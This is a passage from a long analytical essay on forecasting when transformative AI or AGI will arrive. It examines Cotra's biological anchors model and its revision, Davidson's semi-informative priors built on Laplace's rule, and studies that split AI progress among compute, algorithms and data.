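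Because the gap is so large, assumptions about the future strongly affect the forecast. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute kept Cotra's requirement but replaced the trends in price, spending and algorithms with forecasts from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. This gave a 35% probability of TAI by 2070, whereas Cotra's inputs had given about 46% by 2050. Some of the superforecasters' inputs were already wrong by 2023, according to data from Epoch AI. Cotra's own scenarios differ by as much. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the chance of TAI by 2036 as 2% in the report's conservative version (whose median date is 2090), 18% in its best guess and 45% in its aggressive version.

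### The revision to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040 and raised the chance of TAI by 2036 to 35%. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives several reasons, which affect different terms of the formula.

One reason was that compute per dollar in 2020 had been nearly ten times higher than the report assumed. That difference equals about two and a half years of growth at the report's long-run rate.

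Cotra also lowered the requirement, R, for two reasons. She had come to think that automating most AI research would be transformative enough, because the automated researchers could then develop the rest, and this changed the milestone. Training with short horizons also seemed more likely to be sufficient, even for the original milestone. Finally, she expected future growth to come from rising investment as AI became more useful, and from AI systems starting to help with research.

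The change from 2050 to 2040 combined a corrected measurement, an easier milestone, a new opinion about a fixed quantity and faster expected progress. A reader could not have known this from the two dates alone. The revision also left an important input, algorithmic efficiency, largely unchanged. In the comments, a reader asked whether it was now doubling every year instead of every 2.5 years.

### What turned out to be wrong

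That reader had found the largest error. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares the report's inputs with Epoch AI's later measurements. Cotra had roughly predicted the growth in spending, including the data-centre boom, and the fall in the price of compute. But Cotra had expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, and it grew by about 200%. The report also didn't account for developers training their models for longer. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold that Cotra's inputs implied.

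Cotra's estimate for algorithms relied mainly on one study, which found that the compute needed to match the image-recognition model AlexNet halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers can improve much faster on a narrow task with a clear benchmark than on a broad one. Alexander thinks this adjustment went the wrong way, because AlexNet's task was easy and had less room for improvement than frontier AI. Measurement may also explain part of the gap between Cotra's estimate and Epoch AI's figure for frontier models, since Genewein and colleagues use an estimate of roughly threefold a year for the same AlexNet task, which is close to Epoch AI's figure.

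Cotra had warned that this input had received the least time of the four main components. The report nevertheless used single values for its growth rates, and Alexander notes that the researcher Marius Hobbhahn later criticised it for being overconfident as a result. The variance formula supports this criticism. Over eleven orders of magnitude, a 20% uncertainty in growth has the same effect as an uncertainty of 2.2 orders of magnitude in the requirement, not far below the three orders of magnitude that separate the anchors. The actual growth rate, in orders of magnitude a year, was more than twice what the report's long-run trends implied.

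The share of the error that came from algorithms depends on which version of the forecast is the benchmark. Algorithms account for about 77% of the shortfall in growth, measured in logarithms, using Alexander's figures. They account for only 56% using the report's long-run trends, because those trends also had physical compute growing 1.9-fold a year instead of the actual 3.6-fold. The first comparison suits the years just after 2020, when Cotra expected spending to jump. The second matters more for the median forecast date, because most of the predicted wait fell after 2025.

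Using the measured growth of 10.7-fold a year in the simple formula moves the date from 2048 to 2031. Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress moves it to 2035. This supports Alexander's view that a single input caused much of the error and that the rest of the model was sound enough to give a useful forecast.

A re-run of a related model suggests that faster growth may explain less than this. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that kept Cotra's approach to the requirement and added the effect of AI systems on research. It predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) changed two of its inputs, separately and together:

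| Inputs changed | Predicted full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth, from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year | Late 2034 |
| Requirement, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

By Shapley shares, faster growth accounts for about four years of the roughly eleven-year change, and the requirement for about seven. The requirement itself was already fixed, so most of the change came from a new estimate of it. That estimate depends on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which the analysis describes as hard to ground in data. The evidence for faster growth is much stronger.

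Alexander's argument that the anchors have held up is also weaker than it looks. Alexander concludes that the short-horizon anchor, which is based on seconds, is wrong because METR found that models can already do tasks that take people hours. But METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon concerns the feedback a model needs in training. The short-horizon anchor explicitly allowed for models that learn to plan over long periods without much training on long tasks, so success on long tasks does not rule it out.

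The compute that developers have already used gives better evidence about the requirement. With algorithmic progress of threefold a year from mid-2020 to February 2025, Grok-3's 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods. That exceeds the lifetime anchor's median, yet TAI had not arrived. If effective compute kept growing at its recent rate of 10.7-fold a year, the largest training run would pass the medians of the short-, medium- and long-horizon anchors in about 2028, 2031 and 2033, and the evolution anchor in 2037. Uncertainty about the requirement matters less while growth is this fast, because the nine orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and evolution anchors would take nine years to cross, compared with 23 at Cotra's long-run rate.

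A commenter on Astral Codex Ten offers a less charitable explanation of the original error, suggesting that social pressure may have helped set the 2050 date. If so, a better figure for algorithmic progress would have led to offsetting changes elsewhere in the model. The commenter points out that the 2022 revision shortened the timeline in about five other ways, without simply raising algorithmic progress, but concedes that this does not prove the motive. It is still a reason for caution about how well the model would have done with one number changed, because its author had many other numbers to choose.

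### Whether anyone can estimate the requirement

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the method itself. He agrees that AGI arrives when the available hardware reaches the amount required, and that forecasters can plot the growth in available hardware. But he argues that the requirement falls as researchers learn more, and that nobody can plot how their knowledge will grow or how much hardware AGI would need at each level of knowledge.

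Yudkowsky thinks the brain is no guide to how much computing power AGI will need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. They also use computation very differently, so he sees no more reason to expect the amounts of computation to match. Earlier forecasters had made similar comparisons. In 1988, for example, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second and predicted human-level AI by around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match it.

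Cotra treated the estimated requirement as about equally likely to be too high or too low. Yudkowsky replies that an estimate based on the best method known today will predictably be too high, because knowledge accumulates. Someone who knew of no better method than repeating evolution would have estimated more than 10^40 operations, and the discovery of more efficient training methods made that figure irrelevant.

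Cotra's model includes algorithmic progress, which each year reduces the compute needed for a given result. Yudkowsky considers this inadequate because it assumes that developers will use the same approach with less compute. He expects that if AGI arrives in 2040, its developers will have used a different kind of algorithm, whose compute needs have no simple relation to those of a brain-sized network trained with 2020 methods.

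Defenders of the report answer that it does not need to identify the route to AGI. If the known route would work and becomes affordable by 2050, finding a cheaper one first would only bring the date forward. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, makes this argument. It depends on the known route working. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that a scaled-up GPT trained with the methods of the time would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. If he was right, the calculation gives no upper limit on the date.

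Yudkowsky also cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always place human-level AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's median of 2050, published in 2020, fits the rule exactly. The fit is suspicious, but the same model can give other answers. Its conservative version gives 2090, and its aggressive version gives a 45% chance by 2036. That wide range supports another of Yudkowsky's complaints, that the model has enough adjustable inputs to produce almost any date its author finds reasonable.

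Since then, Cotra has mostly looked right about method and Yudkowsky about timing. Alexander finds that progress has remained fairly predictable and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. Around 2024, models began using more compute while they answer, which changed the trend in time horizons, but Alexander does not count this as the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would probably come before 2050 even if the current approach was going to take longer, because researchers would then look for a new one. Forecasts have since moved earlier, and Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models now centre on the 2030s.

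Effective compute has been a good guide to progress so far, but we cannot infer from this record that 10^34 FLOP, or any other figure, is enough for AGI.

If Yudkowsky is right about how the requirement changes, part of the uncertainty about it is uncertainty about future discoveries. Suppose available compute is 6 orders of magnitude short of what today's methods require and grows by one order of magnitude a year, and a discovery could suddenly cut the requirement by 3 orders of magnitude. If somebody makes the discovery in two years, AGI arrives in three years instead of six. If the discovery takes five years, AGI arrives as soon as the method is ready, because developers already have more than enough compute. The earlier calculation of a 92% share assumed that all uncertainty about the requirement concerned a fixed fact. If half of that variance instead came from uncertainty about future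 discoveries, the share already decided would be 46%.

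## What seventy years without AGI say about the next ten

Forecasters who distrust every estimate of the compute AGI requires can instead start from the fact that researchers have been trying to build AGI for seventy years without success. The effort began in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Forecasters can use a standard statistical method to turn a run of failures into a probability of success. For AGI, the result depends more on how hard the forecaster thinks the problem looked in 1956 than on the seventy years of failure.

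### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. Under these assumptions, if an event has failed to happen in each of n trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2).

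If each year of AI research is a trial, the chance of AGI next year is 1/72. If AGI doesn't arrive next year, the chance for the following year is 1/73, and so on. The chance that AGI doesn't arrive in the next ten years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81, so the chance that it does is 10/81, or 12.3%.

This estimate is too high, as Tom Davidson explained in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. Before anyone had tried to build AGI, the same rule would have given it a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, as people already knew in 1956. Seventy years without AGI lower the estimate, but not enough to correct for that initial optimism.

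In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, and gets a 50% chance of it collapsing in its first year. Davidson thinks the rule is acceptable when the main reason to expect something to last is that it already has, and suggests Christianity as an example.

Another problem is that the result depends on the time unit. With one trial a month instead of one a year, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) corrects this. It gives 10/80, or 12.5%, for the next ten years, close to the result with yearly trials, so the unit hardly matters after seventy failures. But the correction leaves the starting assumption just as optimistic.

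### Choosing a better starting assumption

Davidson lets the forecaster choose the probability that the first trial succeeds. If this first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is:

chance for the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

The number v, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how strongly each failure counts. A smaller v makes failures count for more. Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1. When v = 1, the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is:

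k / (N + n + k − 1)

Davidson's central estimate of the first-trial probability is 1/300 a year. After 70 years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next ten is therefore 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379, or about 2.6%. With v at 0.5, the lowest value Davidson favours, the chance is about 2.2%.

In 1956, the same forecaster would have given AGI a 10/309 chance, or 3.2%, of arriving within ten years. Seventy years of failure have lowered this by only 0.6 percentage points, because the forecaster already thought success in any given year was unlikely. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who sees no rain during their first ten days in an unfamiliar country. A traveller who initially put the daily chance of rain at 1/2 would lower it to 1/12, while one who started at 1/50 would lower it only to 1/60.

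The formula gives these chances of AGI in the next ten years for different first-trial probabilities and start dates:

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1650 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2.6% | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| 1/50 | 2.3% | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| 1/100 | 2.1% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols around 1650, and computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable around 2000. The 1650 column is too pessimistic because it weights seventeenth-century years the same as recent ones. When Davidson weighted years by technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounted to only 139 modern years.

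At 1/300 or below, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 barely changes the answer. The first-trial probability matters much more, and it is also the input with the weakest evidence. Davidson drew on four reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some way:

- Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build. Davidson listed 11 scientific and technological advances, with a median completion time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, Davidson's conservative estimate was 1/300, which means a 25% chance of success in a century.
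- Developments that transform work and society. There are perhaps two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Davidson assumed that such developments are likelier in years of faster technological progress, which gave an upper limit of 1/130.
- Other transformative technologies now in development. If researchers are working on ten of these and fewer than one in twenty will succeed in the next decade, the first-trial probability should be below about 1/100.
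- Famous mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians have solved about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year.

Davidson gave the most weight to the first group and the least to the conjectures, which have the best data but resemble AGI least. He preferred a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 and called all four arguments fairly weak. That range gives a 0.9% to 5.6% chance of AGI in the next ten years.

### Counting research or computing instead of years

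A year of AI research in 1960 involved far fewer people and much less computing than a year does now, so Davidson defined two other kinds of trial. One is "a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far", where a researcher-year is a year of work by one person. The other is a 1% rise in the record for compute spent on developing a single AI system. Davidson assumed that each such increase has a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI.

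The research definition comes from an economic model that Jones introduced in 1995:

growth of A per year = δ × L × A^φ

Suppose technology grows at the rate dA/dt = δLA^φ, where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier if φ is positive and harder if φ is negative. As long as φ is below 1, adding up the growth over time gives A = c × R^m, where R is total researcher-years, c is a constant and m = 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% increase in R then raises A by a fixed percentage, which is 2.01% when φ = 0.5 and m is therefore 2. If every 1% improvement in technology is equally likely to produce AGI, so is every 1% increase in total research.

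Davidson then converted the first-trial probability of 1/300 a year into the new units. The number of US researchers grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, so Davidson treated 1/300 as the figure for a field growing at that rate. AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so one year of it counted as about 2.5 years in such a field.

Davidson assumed that five doublings of compute are equivalent to one doubling of total research. He based this on the AlexNet study that Cotra also used, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved about 5.5 times while total research roughly doubled.

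These conversions make it possible to update all three calculations to 2026. The compute row below assumes that the largest training run now uses about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP and will keep growing fourfold a year:

| What counts as a trial | Past failures, in ordinary years | Next ten years, in ordinary years | Chance of AGI in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 70 | 10 | 2.6% |
| 1% more total research | 174 | 25 | 5.0% |
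| 1% more compute in the largest run | 230 | 66 | 11% |

Every row uses the same first-trial probability, but the resulting probability of AGI is four times higher in the last row than in the first. If trials are years, AGI becomes more likely simply because time passes, whereas if trials are increases in compute, the probability depends on continued growth. If the largest training run only doubled each year, the chance of AGI within ten years would be about 6% instead of 11%, and if it stopped growing, the chance would be zero.

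Davidson's own calculations in Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* ran from the end of 2020 to the end of 2036. The end date made them easier to compare with an earlier statement by Holden Karnofsky. The central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% with years as trials, 8% with research and 15% with compute. Davidson combined these, allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and reached a headline probability of 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowered the 8% to 4.6%, largely because fewer years remained.

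Compute has grown much faster than in Davidson's cautious projection, in which the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million. Given the expected fall in prices, that would buy about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3 had passed 10^26 FLOP by February 2025, and with fourfold annual growth from there, the largest run reaches the 2036 figure in mid-2026, ten years early. If attempts at AGI are measured by compute, developers have therefore already made all the attempts that this projection allowed for by 2036, without producing AGI.

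### Why proportional increases matter

If each unit of compute, rather than each 1% increase in compute, counted as an equal trial, the past would be almost irrelevant. Suppose AI developers use five times as much compute each year. If they used 1 unit this year, they used 0.2 last year and 0.04 the year before, for a total of about 1.25 units over all years so far. Next year they will use 5 units, four times that total.

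Laplace's rule would then give AGI about an 80% chance of arriving next year, because 80% of all trials by the end of that year would occur during it. If the year passed without AGI, the rule would give 80% again for the year after. Davidson rejected raw researcher-years for the same reason. If research grew exponentially for a thousand years without producing AGI, a forecaster who counted that way would still be as confident as before that AGI would arrive the next year.

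With proportional trials, each 1% increase counts as one trial, so fivefold annual growth gives about 162 trials every year, and last year counts as much as next year. The same choice of how to count put today's largest training run either 1% or 82% of the way to AGI in the earlier example. Proportional counting makes sense for someone whose uncertainty about how much research or compute AGI needs spans many factors of ten. But it assumes that each proportional step is equally likely to be the one that reaches AGI, and we can't test that assumption using the record of failure.

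### What a record of failure leaves out

The method uses only the fact that AGI does not exist, not how much of it researchers have already built. Davidson shows how much this can matter with a model in which AGI needs several independent capabilities, researchers have worked on all of them since 1956, and Laplace's rule applies to each. If one capability was still missing in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 20%. If two were missing it was 4%, and if three were missing it was 0.8%. The chance is still 0.8% if researchers had already solved 997 out of 1,000, because the capabilities are treated as independent and past successes don't change the odds for the last three. Few people who had seen that much progress would put the chance so low.

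Treating attempts as alike is also unrealistic. One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the framework, objected that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" and called the approach "useless". Davidson concedes that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it hardly affects the answer. In a model where AGI needs ten steps in sequence, the yearly probability starts much lower, but after about fifty years it is within a factor of two of the simple model's. This defence works only for a forecaster who has no idea how many steps remain, because someone who can see that one step remains, or that nine do, should give a very different answer.

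The most serious problem is that seventy years of failure could result from either the difficulty of AGI or a lack of resources. If AGI requires a training run of 10^29 FLOP, every attempt so far was certain to fail, however good the ideas behind it. The failures before 2000 are then almost no evidence about what will happen when developers reach 10^29. But if AGI needs an insight that computing power cannot replace, decades of failure to find it are a reason to expect a long wait.

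A forecaster can allow for resources that earlier researchers lacked by choosing a later start date. In one version, Davidson counted compute only from 10^21 FLOP, about enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks while its developers fixed errors. But choosing that starting point means assuming that earlier failures came from too little compute.

We also cannot tell from the same record whether AGI is hard or impossible. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the failures up to 2020 raise this to 23%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, they raise it to 67%, because the failures are stronger evidence of impossibility for someone who expected AGI to come quickly if it was possible.

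### How much weight the method can bear now

Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* describes someone who went into isolation when AI research began and received only yearly news of the field's inputs and of whether AGI existed yet. The framework estimates what that person should believe before learning anything about what AI systems can do, and Davidson meant this estimate to be a starting point.

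The full report also describes when such a starting point is of little use. People do not need reference classes to predict the next iPhone's release if Apple has announced the date, or when they can measure both the level and speed of progress, as with the number of transistors on a chip. Time horizons and benchmark scores now measure the speed of AI progress fairly well, but they cannot completely replace the starting point because there is no known threshold for AGI.

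Recent progress can still raise the probability a lot. The 2.6% probability equals odds of 10 to 369. If progress as fast as the recent record is 20 times as likely when AGI is less than ten years away as when it is not, the odds become 200 to 369, a probability of 35%. The same evidence would raise the 11% from the compute calculation to 71%. The 71% is probably too high, because growth in compute caused some of the progress and the calculation has already counted that growth.

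The factor of 20 is only an illustration, but any plausible figure deserves more attention than the choice between 1/300 and 1/200. In 2021, Davidson expected the missing evidence to lower the near-term probabilities, because AI systems were still far from matching people at work such as scientific research. The evidence since then has mostly raised those probabilities.

The method is still useful against the argument that AGI must be far away because people have failed to build it for so long. Someone who counts from 1956 and gives AGI less than a 1% chance in the next ten years needs a first-trial probability below about 1/900. They would have had to believe, before research began, that AGI would probably take more than nine centuries.

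## How past progress divides between computing power, data and algorithms

Comparing past AI systems to find what made each one better than the last gives us better evidence of whether earlier researchers lacked computing power, data or ideas than the absence of AGI after seventy years, which could be due to any of them. The answer affects how a forecaster projects effective compute. A shortage of chips would be a serious obstacle if most past gains came from larger training runs, but progress could continue without many more chips if most came from better methods.

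Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, concluded that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply and that neither is negligible. The concept of effective compute also assumes that these gains multiply. Later research suggests that they are harder to separate than this assumption implies.

### Estimates from published models

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known estimate for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

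loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more useful at a steady exponential rate. A small model from 2023 can therefore match a much larger one from 2014.

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two rates combine into a single saving in compute. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They extrapolated a similar rate from 2014 to 2023 and estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore accounted for 42% of the growth in effective compute and physical compute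 for 58%.

The figure of 22,000 is very uncertain. The gain over nine years is 190-fold if the computing power needed for a given performance halves every 14.3 months, and 17 million-fold if it halves every 4.5 months. Ho and colleagues also note that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between models in their data.

They calculated Shapley shares as well, this time for the fall in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5% to 40%, depending on which models they compared:

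| Comparison | More parameters and data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |

Recurrent networks, LSTMs and Transformers are successive designs for language models. The shares for algorithms here are mostly smaller than the 42% above, partly because the Shapley shares divide a fall in perplexity instead of growth in the logarithm of compute. They are also smaller in the later comparisons. Ho and colleagues found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed, so they think the most likely reason is that spending on compute rose sharply.

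### A possible ninefold error

This model assumes that every lab has equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption could badly distort the result, because labs choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

A lab with unusually good methods may need less data to beat its rivals. A statistician who cannot observe the quality of those methods sees only that a model trained on little data did well, and so underestimates how much data matters. Each year of progress then looks equivalent to an enormous increase in data.

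The size of the possible error depends on how much additional data lowers the data-related part of the loss. In the fitted model, 1% more data lowers it by about 0.04% and a year of progress lowers it by about 3.6%, so a year of progress has the same effect as 2.5 times as much data. But in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, 1% more data lowers it by about 0.37%. If that figure is right and a year of progress still lowers it by about 3.6%, a year of progress has the same effect as only about 10% more data. Over nine years, data efficiency rises 3,300-fold under the first estimate and 2.4-fold under the second.

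Whitfill therefore suggests, as a first pass, that the estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. But the estimated rate could instead be too low, because labs with the best methods may also collect the most data, and the model would then attribute some of the gains from their methods to data. Whitfill tested this on simulated data in which algorithms improved by 45% a year. The method estimated 93% when better algorithms went with less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they went with more data (a correlation of 0.5).

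In a review for Epoch AI, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". But the objection doesn't establish a factor of nine. Ho and colleagues had attributed their low figure for data to the range of model sizes they studied, and Whitfill concedes that the studies could differ for many other reasons.

Compute and algorithms also both improved over time, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. On its own, this only makes the estimate less precise, while labs' choices bias it.

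### Removing innovations one at a time

Experiments avoid this bias because the researchers choose both the algorithm and the compute. In an ablation experiment, they remove one innovation from a modern system and measure how many times more compute the system then needs to match its original performance. This multiple is the innovation's compute-equivalent gain.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports such experiments on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Most of the gains were modest. A better way of keeping the numbers inside the network stable gave a 1.87-fold gain, a newer training procedure 1.67-fold, a newer way of representing each word's position 1.44-fold, and a change to the function that each artificial neuron applies 1.17-fold. Changing how the learning rate varies during training made a difference of less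 than 5%.

Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from switching from an LSTM to a Transformer, predicts that the modern system needs 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but the measured reduction was 7.9 times. For four changes made since the first Transformers, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain was 1.33 times.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest an explanation using cars. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine might run worse than the original Model T, because its other parts are designed for a different engine. Someone who tested the engine this way would overestimate how much engines had improved. Similarly, removing one innovation from a modern AI system can reduce performance more than lacking it did in an older system, so multiplying the individual gains does not give the correct total.

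The experiments also fall short of 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues reach only about 76-fold, even after including published estimates for better data and for innovations that are hard to test at small scale. That leaves a gap of about 290-fold.

### Gains that grow with compute

The gap may exist because some innovations help much more in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a summary of it forward. A Transformer, a design from 2017, can draw directly on any earlier token in the passage.

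To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a better loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. The reason is that the reducible part of the loss, which training can still remove, fell at different speeds:

Transformer: reducible loss ∝ compute^−0.093

LSTM: reducible loss ∝ compute^−0.067

With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with compute. The smaller changes since 2017 and the newer training procedure barely altered the exponent.

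A second scale-dependent innovation was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Under their rule, a model trained with 100 times more compute would have about 29 times as many parameters and use 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, the DeepMind team that trained the Chinchilla model found that both should grow about equally, so 100 times more compute means about ten times more of each. Following the older rule wastes little compute at small budgets but more and more as budgets grow.

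Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated all these gains to a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

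Two innovations therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. A factor of 6.5 in the 22,000-fold estimate remains unexplained and could come from better data, smaller innovations or an error in the extrapolation. On a budget of 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations might yield only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give hardware over ten years.

These results come from very small models, with Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho calls the extrapolation, which spans about five orders of magnitude, heroic. Over that range, a small error in the exponents becomes a large error in the total. If the gap between the exponents is wrong by 25% in either direction, the total gain falls from 3,360-fold to 485-fold or rises to 35,860-fold, even with the measured results at 10^16 FLOP held fixed. The two scale-dependent innovations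 still account for most of the gain in both cases, so their 88% share is more reliable than the 3,360-fold total. But a better-tuned LSTM could weaken that conclusion too, since researchers have spent far more effort on learning how to scale Transformers.

Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate of the Transformer's contribution is very different: a 7.2-fold gain, or about 20% of all algorithmic progress. They assumed that a Transformer lowers loss by a fixed percentage, which leaves little room for the gain to grow with scale. It rose only from 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10^25. Versions of their model in which the exponents could change over time fitted the historical data about equally well, so those data cannot establish which assumption is right.

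Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many incremental changes. The small-scale experiments are evidence against this view for model architecture and training methods up to 2023, but they provide little evidence about data or about techniques developers have introduced since then.

### Why credit is hard to date

Some improvements needed only new ideas. In 2022, the researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt Yann LeCun and colleagues' 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, modern training techniques cut the network's errors by 60% without changing its size. The techniques would have helped in 1989 if anyone had known them, although researchers probably needed later computers to discover and test them.

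A similar experiment used programs that solve logical puzzles known as SAT problems. Researchers ran 2019 programs on 1999 computers, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better algorithms had helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

This kind of comparison is ambiguous when an innovation's benefit depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a Transformer needed 77 times less compute than an LSTM at 2017 budgets. They calculate that the advantage of modern Transformers grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger. At that rate, the advantage would grow from 77 times to about 1,400 times in six years. The Transformer dates from 2017, but most of its benefit in 2023 depended on compute that developers had bought since then.

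The Transformer's share of the combined progress depends on the method for dividing credit. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, or 4,750-fold over the six years. Measured in logarithms, the Transformer's share is 28% if we credit it only with the 77-fold gain available in 2017, and 46% if we also credit it with the gain that came with scale. The Shapley share, which splits the overlap equally, is 37%.

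The same problem affects forecasts. Some of today's methods may deliver most of their benefit only in training runs that nobody can afford yet, and tests on small models might not reveal which ones. That progress would then be due to both past ideas and future compute. It would slow down if compute grew more slowly, and AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips would make less progress of this kind.

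The measured rate of progress depends on what we compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. These models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary Transformers of the same size stays at about twofold.

A forecaster therefore has to measure progress relative to the same methods used to set the requirement. Combining the 63% yearly gain over LSTMs with a requirement based on today's Transformers would make the forecast too early.

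### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of the residual that researchers call algorithmic progress. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho gives a reason to take this seriously. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would use compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

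Developers have moved from training on lightly filtered web pages to training on carefully selected text, much of it written by other AI models to teach specific skills. According to the review, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and the data company Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the contributions of data and algorithms directly. For each stage of progress between 2019 and 2025, they took one publicly documented method of building and training a model and one public text dataset. They trained models on different combinations of method and dataset, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the oldest dataset to the newest improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest method to the newest was equivalent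 to using 3.7 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

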